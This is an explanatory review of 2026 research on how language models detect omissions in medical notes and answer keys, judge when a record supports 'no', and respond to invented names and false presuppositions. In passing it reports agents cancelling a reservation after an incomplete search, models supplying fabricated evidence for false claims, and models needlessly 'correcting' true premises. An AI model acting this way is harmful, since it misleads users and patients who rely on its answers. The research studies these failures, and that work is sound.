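Reviewing other models' work is a more common use of language models than comparing two copies of a poem, and the reviewer often has no complete version to compare against. For example, doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The usual check is a "judge", a second model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems.

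Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges notice facts missing from medical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with an intact version and a version with one error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact, such as an allergy, and in the other 202 it was an added or altered statement. Removing every trace of a fact was hard because medical notes repeat information, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed inspection.

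Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge, which differed in what the prompt told them to check, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether they judged once or eight times. They measured how often each judge scored the flawed note below the intact version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. The judges got 79% to 94% of pairs right when statements were added or altered, and 50% to 63% when statements were omitted. Two of the eight designs showed the same pattern when run on a Gemini model.

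In practice, a judge sees only one version of a note and has no other version to compare it with. The design that flagged the most notes with omissions flagged 42.3% of them, but it also flagged 32.1% of the intact notes. Explicit instructions to look for omissions, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation all changed how readily judges flagged notes, but none made a judge reliably better at distinguishing notes with omissions from intact ones.

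Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task and texts were different, so this is only weak evidence.

The marker that helped in AbsenceBench is no use to a judge. Whoever inserts it must already know where the gap is.

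### Reviewers of answer keys

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to correct word lists without a source to compare them with, such as the transcript that accompanies a medical note. They gave models an answer key that was supposed to list every word with a certain meaning, according to the dictionary database WordNet. Some keys were complete, some contained two wrong words and some lacked two right ones. The model had to say which words to remove and which to add.

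The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 caught 70.6% of the wrong words but restored only 10.0% of the missing ones, a ratio of about 7 to 1. At 14 billion parameters, the figures were 86.0% and 14.8%, or about 6 to 1. At 72 billion, the ratio fell to 2.3 to 1 because the model restored 37.5% of the missing words. But it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for every complete key, compared with about one for the smaller models. Proposing more additions would by itself tend to increase the number of missing words restored.

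GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, caught 85.8% of the wrong words and restored 56.9% of the missing ones. This ratio of about 1.5 looks even more balanced, but the model also proposed additions to 84.2% of the complete keys. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with short word lists and simple rules, such as "contains a double letter", so that the right answer was always clear. In this version, GPT-5.1 caught 94.3% of wrong entries and restored 63.6% of missing ones, but made additions to 54.4% of complete keys.

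Chen and colleagues subtract the rate of these false alarms from the detection rates. On the word lists, that leaves about 30 points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the WordNet keys, the figure for missing words is negative. By this measure, the frontier model reports omissions about as often when nothing is missing as when something is.

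The subtraction probably overcorrects. Any addition to a complete key counts as a false alarm, but an addition counts as a detection only if it is one of the words the researchers removed, which a random suggestion would seldom be. WordNet also lacks some real synonyms, so a few of the false alarms may have been right. The ratio of 1.5 overstates GPT-5.1's performance and the corrected figure understates it, but on both measures the model is better at catching wrong entries than at finding missing ones.

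Even a perfect reviewer would face part of this difficulty. Suppose a key for "of great size" lists "big" and "large". A reviewer who knows every word's meaning can confirm both entries and still not know whether the key is complete, because those checks give the same results whether or not "sizeable" also belongs there. To find the omission, the reviewer has to think of "sizeable". Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a reviewer who is not told how many members the set has, or that it is complete, cannot certify that nothing is missing without checking every candidate. The reviewer may still happen to notice an omission, but can identify a wrong entry by checking that entry alone.

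### Turning an absence into a checklist

The short program that solves AbsenceBench checks whether each line of the original appears in the copy, rather than looking for a gap. Fox and colleagues gave their judges the same kind of procedure. In the first version, one model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades the rest by importance. The judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second version uses a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and then check each one, with room to reason before it answers.

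| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps, flag if a critical fact is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and then checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Unfiltered list of about 62 facts, flag if any is not fully covered | 99.0% | 98.7% |

A checklist helps because each item gives the judge something to look for. "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" contains words that could match the note, while "Is anything missing?" does not. The form of the answer matters even more than the list. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, it ranked 63% of omission pairs correctly, up from 57%. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised this to 79%. One missing fact among nearly forty barely changes an overall impression.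 Averaging the separate verdicts obscures the omission again, since intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

Extra reasoning partly substitutes for the list. It raised the ordinary judge's score from 57% to 67% without a list, and to 70% with one. It also made judges better at spotting added and altered statements, so the gap between detecting these errors and detecting omissions did not shrink.

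The checklist methods still miss most omissions, and the last row of the table shows that a checklist can also flag too much. A sensible note leaves out some of what was said in a consultation, so the checklist should include only what belongs in the note, and a person or system has to decide what that is. Both methods also fail when a fact is removed from its proper place but still appears elsewhere, for instance when the examination section no longer records a finding that the diagnosis relies on. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases and the separate steps caught none. A judge that answers "present" in these cases is literally correct, because the checklist item covers only whether the fact appears in the note, not whether it appears in the right section.

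Fox and colleagues built their test by listing facts and removing one, which may give methods that list facts an advantage. They respond that a cruder fact-listing procedure with different prompts ranked pairs about as well, and that a doctor sided with the checklist method in all ten disagreements they reviewed. But the doctor was one of the authors, and ten cases are few. On real notes from commercial scribes, which are a tougher test, the single prompt's cut-off would have flagged 44% of the notes in which a review panel had confirmed no fault. The cut-off became usable only after Fox and colleagues reset it.

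When a rule defines which items belong, a model can produce the checklist itself. In Chen and colleagues' word-list experiments, GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 67.3% when it had to list all the matching words at once, and 97.6% when it could first reason through the candidates. Writing the rule as a small program worked even for weak models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 25.9% when it listed the words and 99.9% when it wrote a program to select them. Writing code may also work on AbsenceBench. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, which collects published results, has a May 2026 entry for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a system labelled as using code. The system scored 98.6 on poems, 100 on numbers and 44.7 on code changes. The label does not show how the system worked or why its score on code changes was so low.

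No rule generates all the words that mean "of great size", and no transcript lists them. A model can still list candidates from memory and check each one, but it will miss any word it didn't think of. Chen and colleagues tried this approach by asking a model for a set ten times, pooling the answers and having the same model judge each candidate. The pool never held more than 55% of the true members. The model was also poor at rejecting its own wrong suggestions, and the final sets were no better overall than those from a single attempt.

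## Experiments on when a record is complete enough to support "no"

A model that reads a list of conference papers and finds no title containing "calibrated retrieval" still has to decide whether the answer is "no" or "unknown". Two benchmarks published in 2026 test that decision separately from the search. In CROWN-QA, models mostly have to infer a source's coverage from its description in the prompt, and they tend to answer "no" too readily. ClosureBench prompts specify which parts of a record are complete, and several models answer "unknown" too readily.

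### Identical lists from different sources

Min and colleagues built CROWN-QA around 2,500 pairs of questions about invented student records, grant exclusions, drug contraindications, policy rules and conference proceedings. The two versions in a pair ask the same question and show the same facts, which never include the one asked about. They differ only in how they describe the source. In the "calibrated retrieval" example, the same list of titles supports "no" if it comes from the conference-wide index, but not if it comes from the keyword search or the main-track index.

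Each pair contains one source that supports "no" and one that doesn't. In half of the pairs, the inadequate source is incomplete, and in the other half it is complete but has the wrong scope. A model that always says "no", or always says "unknown", therefore gets exactly one version of every pair right.

Min and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and one commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5. With a plain prompt, the over-closure rate was 37.2% for Qwen, 40.8% for Haiku and 76.0% for Gemma. Under-closure was less common, at 21.6% for Qwen, 11.8% for Haiku and 0.9% for Gemma. Haiku got both versions of a pair right more often than the other models, but only 47.6% of the time. Some of the over-closure may come from the prompt, which offered the labels "certified negative" and "unknown" without defining them. A model could take "certified negative" to mean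 only that the item isn't on the list.

The models handled partial sources worse than sources with the wrong scope. Haiku answered "no" to both versions in 67.9% of the pairs with a partial source, but in only 13.3% of the pairs with a wrong-scope source. Qwen and Gemma showed the same difference. A wrong-scope source is complete in its own terms, so it could still mislead a model that relies only on signs of completeness. The mismatch may be easier to detect because it leaves words to compare, such as "main track" in the source and "all tracks" in the question, whereas a partial source may offer no such contrast.

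### When the type of source is the only clue

The prompts express coverage in four ways. Some state it ("this is the complete list"), some paraphrase it ("the official registry of all" the relevant items), and some only imply it through the type of source. The rest mention a complete source but don't establish that the facts shown are its full contents.

In one of the implied pairs, the question is whether the invented conference MLConf 2025 published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions show the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The version that takes them from the "master index" for the proceedings supports "no", but the one that takes them from the "highlights digest" doesn't.

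The next table covers the pairs with a partial source. It gives the percentage in which each model got both versions right after the prompt had explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning:

| How the prompt expresses coverage | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it | 94.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Paraphrases it | 97.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Implies it through the type of source | 8.7 | 15.1 | 6.4 |
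| Mentions a complete source that doesn't settle it | 33.3 | 75.6 | 61.5 |

All three models can apply the rule when the prompt makes the coverage clear. When the type of source was the only clue, they judged the complete version correctly 82% to 100% of the time under the four main prompts, but judged the partial version correctly 0% to 28% of the time. Min and colleagues conclude that models often recognise implied completeness but treat implied partial coverage as complete.

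The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the models say "no" to most lists of either kind. With the plain prompt, Gemma said "no" every time, which gave it a perfect score on the complete sources and zero on the partial ones. Haiku had the largest difference for any model and prompt, saying "no" for 99.4% of the complete sources and 81.7% of the partial ones. Changing a phrase such as "master index" to one such as "highlights digest" moved the rate of "no" by at most 18 percentage points, so a high score on the complete sources is weak evidence that a model has recognised completeness.

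Some source names are also less clear than others. A "highlights digest" obviously leaves things out, but a reader might be unsure whether an "update bulletin" does. Min and colleagues took the correct answers from the settings that generated each item and checked a sample by hand, so the scores don't show how often ordinary readers would agree with those answers. However, models failed on all four kinds of partial source, including the digests.

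### What different prompts changed

Min and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the errors. These are the rates of over-closure and under-closure across all the pairs, in percent:

| Prompt | Qwen: over | Qwen: under | Haiku: over | Haiku: under | Gemma: over | Gemma: under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2 | 21.6 | 40.8 | 11.8 | 76.0 | 0.9 |
| States the rule | 26.9 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 44.6 | 5.4 |
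| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 7.8 | 24.8 | 4.9 |
| Rule and "if uncertain, say unknown" | 13.0 | 30.6 | 12.1 | 21.7 | 31.0 | 6.8 |
| Rule and a second look at the answer | 8.8 | 42.3 | 16.6 | 13.1 | 51.8 | 2.0 |
| Certificate | 20.4 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 55.6 | 1.9 |

Stating the rule reduced over-closure in all three models, but Haiku and Gemma also answered "unknown" more often about complete sources. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of pairs with both answers right to 68.1% for Qwen, 79.8% for Haiku and 70.9% for Gemma. Qwen's gain came from better answers about complete sources, but its accuracy on sources with the wrong scope fell by 11.1 points.

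Telling Qwen to say "unknown" when uncertain halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure. When given a second look, Qwen moved towards "unknown" and Gemma towards "no". Min and colleagues conclude that prompting redistributes errors without consistently removing them. This fits Qwen's results, but Gemma improved when told to prefer "unknown". Its over-closure fell by 13.6 points, while its under-closure rose by only 1.4 points.

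The certificate prompt also helped locate where the judgment fails. It asks the model to write down what the question covers, what the source covers and how completely, and then whether the source is complete for the question. A script looked for the earliest wrong entry in each incorrect certificate. This was most often the description of the source, which accounted for 50.1% of Qwen's errors, 45.4% of Haiku's and 72.0% of Gemma's. The models described both the question and the source adequately but then drew the wrong conclusion in 25.5% of Qwen's errors, 30.7% of Haiku's and only 1.3% of Gemma's.

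This agrees with the high scores on stated coverage, since in both results much of the difficulty lies in working out what the source contains. But the certificate records what a model wrote, which may not match how it reached its verdict. Filling in a certificate also made Gemma's over-closure worse than stating the rule did.

### Conference proceedings and drug labels

To test whether the pattern holds outside invented records, Min and colleagues made 533 sets of questions from real documents. About half use the proceedings of language-technology conferences, and the rest use American drug labels. Each set has a complete version of the source text, a version that is complete for a narrower scope, and a partial version. In one set, the question is whether the "Warnings and Precautions" section of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees the full section,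 one numbered subsection, or the label's "Highlights", which carry a statement that they don't include all the information needed to use the drug.

With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models gave the right answer at these rates, in percent:

| Model and documents | Complete | Narrower scope | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, proceedings | 88.7 | 99.6 | 66.5 |
| Haiku, proceedings | 100.0 | 98.1 | 27.8 |
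| Gemma, proceedings | 100.0 | 93.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen, drug labels | 94.8 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Haiku, drug labels | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemma, drug labels | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The models made few errors on the drug labels under this prompt. The labels' numbered headings show where each section begins and ends, and the Highlights include a statement that they are incomplete. The partial version of the proceedings shows only some of the titles from the two collections that the question covers, but Haiku and Gemma usually treated it as complete. The weakness on implied partial coverage therefore also appears with real titles, although Qwen did far better on them than on the invented pairs.

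Small changes to the prompt greatly affected answers about the same documents. When the prompt stated the rule but didn't ask for reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, even those with complete evidence. Given the same prompts, Gemma answered "no" almost every time.

### Following a stated rule

For ClosureBench, Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios and asked models about each one under the open-world assumption, the closed-world assumption and local closure, for 960 questions in all. Every prompt explains which of these rules applies and lists the kinds of fact for which the record is complete, so the models don't have to infer what it covers.

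In the deployment example, Service F's approval is missing from the record, so the correct answer and the action that follows from it depend on the rule:

| Rule in the prompt | Complete kinds of fact | "Service F may go live" | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world assumption | None | Unknown | Ask for information |
| Closed-world assumption | All five in the record | False | Deny |
| Local closure | Approvals and permissions to go live | False | Deny |

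Under local closure, models most often err by answering "unknown" instead of "no", even though the prompt lists permissions to go live as a complete kind of fact. The prompt also specifies that a missing fact of a complete kind is false even if no entry denies it.

In 128 of the scenarios, the recorded facts settle the question and the rule makes no difference. The other 192 have answers that change with the rule. A program that treated every gap as unknown would get all 384 questions from the settled scenarios right. It would also get 192 right under the open-world assumption and the 96 local-closure questions where the record leaves the relevant kind of fact open. That makes 672 out of 960, or 70%, although the program never changes its answer when the rule changes. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore also count how many of the 192 changing scenarios a model gets right under all three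 rules:

| Model | All questions | Changing scenarios, all three rules right | Local closure, "no" is correct | Local closure, "unknown" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
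| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |

Under local closure, the two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium never said "no" when the record left the matter open. But when the prompt declared the relevant facts complete, they failed to say "no" in 38% to 50% of cases, often answering "unknown". Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small sometimes said "no" when the matter was open and sometimes failed to say it when the relevant facts were declared complete.

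Llama 4 Maverick nearly solved the benchmark, which suggests that the questions are clear and that not all language models fail this way. Maverick came out in 2025 and the DeepSeek and Mistral models in 2026, so its success isn't explained by being newer. Scout, from the same Llama 4 family, did worst.

### Actions, competing sources and changing rules

Belardinelli and colleagues also turned the truth values into decisions to approve, deny or ask for information. When the rule required a denial, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium asked for more information in 21% to 23% of cases, Llama 4 Scout did so in 46%, and Maverick never did. For Service F, an unnecessary question would delay the decision without letting an unapproved service go live. Such a question could be more harmful where "no" permits something, as when a complete list of contraindications doesn't include a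 patient's condition.

Another extension gives the model two sources, one complete for certain kinds of fact and one partial. The model must answer the question, choose the source that settles it and say how it treated the gap. Mistral Medium never treated a gap in the partial source as a "no", but it also failed to treat a gap in the complete source as a "no" in 28.6% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Flash made the opposite error more often. It treated a gap in the partial source as a "no" in 29.7% of cases, and failed to do so for the complete source in only 4.7%. This reversed its bias from the basic test, where it had been much too reluctant to say "no" under local closure.

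A third extension changes the rule during a conversation. At first every kind of fact is open, so the answer is "unknown". Next the prompt declares everything complete, and the answer becomes "no". Finally the prompt replaces this declaration with a shorter list of the kinds of fact that are complete. In half of the 100 conversations, the shorter list still covers the question, so the answer should stay "no". Mistral Medium wrongly went back to "unknown" in 33.3% of those cases, Mistral Small in 78.7% and Llama 4 Scout in 97.3%. These models seem to go back to "unknown" because fewer kinds of fact are declared complete, even though the one in question still is.

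### Why the errors run in opposite directions

The two benchmarks can't establish that models rely too much on an unfamiliar source and too little on an explicit declaration. No model was tested on both, and the benchmarks differ in several other ways.

The choice of models could explain part of the contrast. Qwen and Gemma gave nearly opposite answers about the same proceedings, and two models from the Llama 4 family came first and last on ClosureBench. Different models might have reversed the overall tendency on either test.

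Prompt wording also affects whether a model answers "no", including on real documents. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano fill in 17 fields for each of thousands of hospital discharge summaries. The options for each field were "yes", "no" and "not documented", and three differently worded prompts asked for the same information. Of the 24,523 disagreements between prompts, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and 1.9% were between "yes" and "no".

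Changing the model had an even larger effect. On the three-way fields, GPT-5.4-nano and the full GPT-5.4 agreed only weakly when given the same prompt, scoring 0.32 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Merging "no" with "not documented" raised agreement to about 0.7. Murin's study had no correct answers to compare with, so it shows that the answers varied, but not which prompt or model was right. The fields also called for "no" only when a summary explicitly denied something, which is simpler to judge than whether a record is complete enough to support "no". Even so, rewording the prompt changed which summaries the models treated as denials and which they treated as silent.

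The wording of the answer options may also matter. The negative option in CROWN-QA is "certified negative", which the full instructions tie to the evidence provided. In ClosureBench it is "false", which sounds like a claim about the world, and a model might be less likely to make that claim just because a record doesn't mention something. Huang, Hou and colleagues describe a similar tendency in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, where models sometimes answer "unknown" to logic questions even though the premises determine the answer. Swapping the labels between the two benchmarks would test this explanation.

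DeepSeek V4 Flash provides the best evidence that format matters. It was too cautious with a list of complete facts but too ready to say "no" with two named sources. These opposite errors fit better with the idea that models pick up on surface features of the task, which sometimes point towards "no" and sometimes towards "unknown". A fixed preference for either answer would not easily explain both errors.

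### Evidence from stronger models

Neither benchmark paper tested the strongest models of 2026. The nearest evidence on following a stated rule comes from *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to apply four different readings of "not" to sets of logical rules. For example, if A holds when B does not, and B holds when A does not, there are two consistent outcomes, one with A and one with B. The answer to whether A holds is "yes" if one consistent outcome is enough, "no" if A must hold in all of them, and "undetermined" under a reading that allows a third value.

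Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed every reading correctly on all the main test items. Three smaller open-weight models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the reading, and changed more than half of their answers when Bao and colleagues changed only the order of the rules. OpenAI's older o4-mini was nearly perfect except on undetermined cases, where it scored 81%, mainly because it answered "false" instead of "undetermined".

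The weaker models improved when they only had to translate the rules into a logic program and a solver worked out the answers. On one set of 44 puzzles, their scores rose from 49–62% to 74–95%. Stronger models would therefore probably do well on ClosureBench, where the prompt also supplies the rule. But the main puzzles were all about the same size, and none required a model to infer what a source covers.

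*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that problem. It studies agents, models that can use tools and take actions. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. Two reservations match, but the search tool returns only the first. An agent that cancels it without asking has in effect concluded that there is no other matching reservation.

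Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the newest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026. When a note beside the result warned that other reservations might also match, these models went ahead in 3% to 14% of runs, compared with 79% for earlier models. When the warning appeared only in the description of the search tool, the newest models went ahead in 38% to 81% of runs. The models had the same information about coverage in both cases but used it much less reliably when it was separate from the result.

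The newest models went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs when there was no warning in either place. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the tool, because its description matched that of a search that returns every match. An agent that trusted the description could not tell that the list was incomplete.

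## Experiments with names of things that do not exist

PhantomBench tests models with questions about more than 60,000 invented names, without giving them a document to consult. A model can rely only on its training, and nothing in the question indicates how much of the world that training covered.

### How the names were made

Jung and Gonen derived 62,411 names from 17 collections of real names. About 36,900 are terms from medicine, science and law. The other 25,500 or so are names of particular things, mostly events such as festivals, elections and accidents.

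To make terms, a program splits words and joins the pieces, keeping common beginnings and endings intact. For example, it combines "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". The program then replaces half the words of a real term, either with invented words, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", or with real ones, as in "levamisole dermatitis". It forms event names such as "Battle for Wagner", and other names such as "Methods in Intelligent Human", by joining a common phrase to a rarer one.

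Jung and Gonen searched the corpus for each name in four styles of capitalisation and discarded any that turned up. They asked four kinds of question about the rest: whether the thing exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each reply as an abstention or not. Replies that denied the thing exists, expressed doubt, asked for context or answered a corrected question all counted as abstentions. On a sample of 120 replies, Gemini's labels agreed with those of four human annotators at least about as well as the annotators' labels agreed with one another.

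### Asking whether and asking what

Jung and Gonen tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,060 of the invented terms. The model wrongly treated 30 terms (2.8%) as real when asked whether they existed, and 371 (35.0%) when asked what they meant. It therefore explained at least 341 terms that it did not accept as real when asked directly.

The table gives the percentage of replies that treated the invented thing as real, for several of the 21 models in the study:

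| Model | Terms: existence | Terms: meaning | Terms: date | Events and works: existence | Events and works: meaning | Events and works: date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7 | 33.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 33.7 | 37.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 |
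| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 15.9 | 11.8 |

Six small open-weight models answered questions about the full set of names. Their rates averaged 16.2% for existence and 33.4% for meaning, but varied widely between models. The existence rates ranged from 4.8% for Qwen 3 8B to 46.5% for Gemma 3 12B, and the meaning rates from 11.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 86.7% for Gemma 3. Without Gemma 3, the averages fall to about 10% and 23%, so the rate for meaning is still roughly double the rate for existence.

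Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, shows no gap for events and works. It accepted well over a quarter of the invented names in those categories even when it was asked whether they existed.

### Why a question about meaning gets more false answers

In Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, at least, a false presupposition is not enough to make the model go along with the user and treat a nonexistent term as real. "When did it first emerge?" presupposes that the term exists, just as "What does it mean?" does. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro treated only 2.3% of the terms as real when asked about dates, slightly fewer than when asked whether they existed. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern more strongly.

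Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning allow more acceptable answers than questions about dates. Readers can also work out what some invented terms would mean. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so "levamisole dermatitis" would presumably be a skin inflammation caused by the drug, but nothing in the phrase suggests a date. The judge accepts such a reading if the model presents it as a guess, but counts a flat definition as an error. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 371 errors may therefore be sensible readings given without a caveat, which is a milder fault than making up a history for the term. This doesn't explain why GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 also treated the invented terms as real in most questions about dates.

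*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) provides a cleaner test of presupposition by keeping each claim the same and changing only how firmly the user assumes it. The test uses about 13,000 true and false claims on health, science and general knowledge. Each claim appears in five versions, from a neutral question, through one that takes supporting evidence for granted, to a demand for an article that defends the claim with citations. Models agreed with false claims more often when the wording was firmer. With reasoning switched on, they failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims overall and 37% to 70% in the most demanding version.

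Firm wording therefore matters, although the two strongest versions also change the task. A user who demands an article in favour of a claim is asking for advocacy, and a model might write it whatever its assessment of the claim. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning steps before siding with the claim. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a piece of writing.

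### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models did not always make fewer errors on invented names, although they contain information about more real names, which might make invented ones easier to recognise. In the Qwen 3 family, the error rate on the meaning of invented events and works fell from 31.0% at 1.7 billion parameters to 9.9% at 14 billion, but rose to 23.5% at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was slightly better than the 8-billion one at denying that invented terms existed (10.9% errors against 14.3%), but almost twice as likely to define them (50.9% against 26.4%).

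The reasoning models in PhantomBench did well on questions about existence and badly on almost everything else, which resembles the AbstentionBench results. But Jung and Gonen did not compare them with versions of the same models that don't reason, so other differences in training could be responsible. When GPT-OSS 20B reasoned for longer, its error rate on the meaning of terms fell from 54.8% to 41.0%. However, at the higher reasoning setting it often ran out of space before answering. It finished only 80% of its replies about meaning and 25% of those about place, and the error rates leave out the unfinished ones.

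Sathyanathan and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same models. Turning it on raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but not always through better judgement. Qwen 3 8B became more likely to disagree with claims, whether true or false, so its accuracy rose from 54.7% to 67.2% on false claims but fell from 76.8% to 69.8% on true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both.

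Specialist training had mixed effects too. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, treated invented medical terms as real in 47.2% of replies, compared with 90.1% for the general model. BioMistral did so more often than the general Mistral model on medical terms (76.0% against 66.8%), as did the legal model SaulLM on legal terms (89.7% against 63.8%).

### Invented names and rare real ones

PhantomBench's main score doesn't count needless abstentions, so Jung and Gonen also tested eight models on common real names, with at least 500 matches in the corpus, and rare ones, with no more than 15. Across 64 combinations of model, kind of question and kind of name, the abstention rate for invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare real names, but only 0.322 with the rate for common ones.

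Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones in research. The result also suggests that models respond to how familiar a name is rather than to whether the thing exists. Familiarity can't distinguish an obscure festival from an imaginary one. Other researchers have looked for a signal of familiarity inside models. However, a correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal, and the 64 combinations aren't independent tests because they come from eight models.

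Most of the eight models abstained more on invented names than on common ones. But the three with the highest abstention rates on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real things, so part of their good score comes from a general tendency to abstain. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among the eight, so its 2.8% on existence could come from an ability to spot invented terms or from a tendency to treat unusual ones as doubtful.

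Jung and Gonen acknowledge that some names on the list may belong to real things, since the corpus search finds only exact matches and the text ends in 2023. For example, the "Dock Hill miners' strike" sounds like a real event that a local newspaper might have reported. Such names would slightly inflate the error rates, but they can't explain why one question gets many more false answers than another when both are asked about the same terms.

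The odd names of some events are a more awkward problem. Two people rated a sample of names for specificity on a five-point scale, and the invented events and works scored 2.64, against 3.62 for rare real ones. A vague name can match something real by accident, which may be one reason Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted so many of these names.

PhantomBench scores an abstention as a success even if the reply also contains a fabrication. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that the judge had counted as abstentions and checked their claims on the web. Eleven of the replies (17.2%) contained something false or nonexistent. For example, Qwen 3 8B's reply about the invented "Delta Air train crash" stated that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name, but then described a train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

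### Rejecting false presuppositions without rejecting true ones

Researchers were studying questions with false presuppositions well before PhantomBench. In 2021 Kim and colleagues found them in 21% of a set of natural questions. CREPE, which Yu and colleagues published in 2023, took its questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and 25% of them had a false presupposition. FalseQA, from the same year, pairs false-premise questions with ordinary ones and trains models to tell them apart. Since then, a common method has been to have a model list a question's presuppositions and check each one before answering.

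Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that this method and similar ones have a drawback. Across four datasets and several model families, techniques that caught more false presuppositions generally also led models to "correct" more true ones. Simply asking the question gave the best results on ordinary questions and some of the worst on questions with a false presupposition.

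Which approach is better depends on how common false presuppositions are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real chatbot questions and found one in about 13%. They scored replies from 1 to 5 and weighted the two kinds of question accordingly:

expected score = 0.13 × (score on false-presupposition questions) + 0.87 × (score on ordinary questions)

At these weights, a technique has to gain about 6.7 points on the first kind for every point it loses on the second. Simply asking the question scored best. The sample is small, and if the true share were 25%, as in CREPE, a gain of 3 points would be enough to offset each point lost. The formula also counts a needless correction and an endorsed falsehood as equally bad, which seems wrong for medicine, because reading an unnecessary correction does a patient less harm than keeping a mistaken belief about a treatment.

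To find the weak step, Wang and colleagues gave models the presuppositions directly and asked whether each was true. On Cancer-Myth, a set of questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% to 98% of the false presuppositions, depending on its sources and settings, but accepted only 13% to 33% of the true ones. On simpler facts about named people and things, it accepted 51% to 76% of the true ones, doing best when it could search the web. Wang and colleagues conclude that models reject what they cannot confirm, which is a form of over-closure.

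It also affects how to interpret the answers to PhantomBench's existence questions. A model biased towards answering "no" to verification questions will deny that most invented terms exist, even if it hasn't recognised them as invented. When the same model is asked for a definition, it isn't verifying anything, so nothing prompts it to deny that the term exists. A bias towards denial on existence questions and towards acceptance on definition questions could produce much of the gap between the two.

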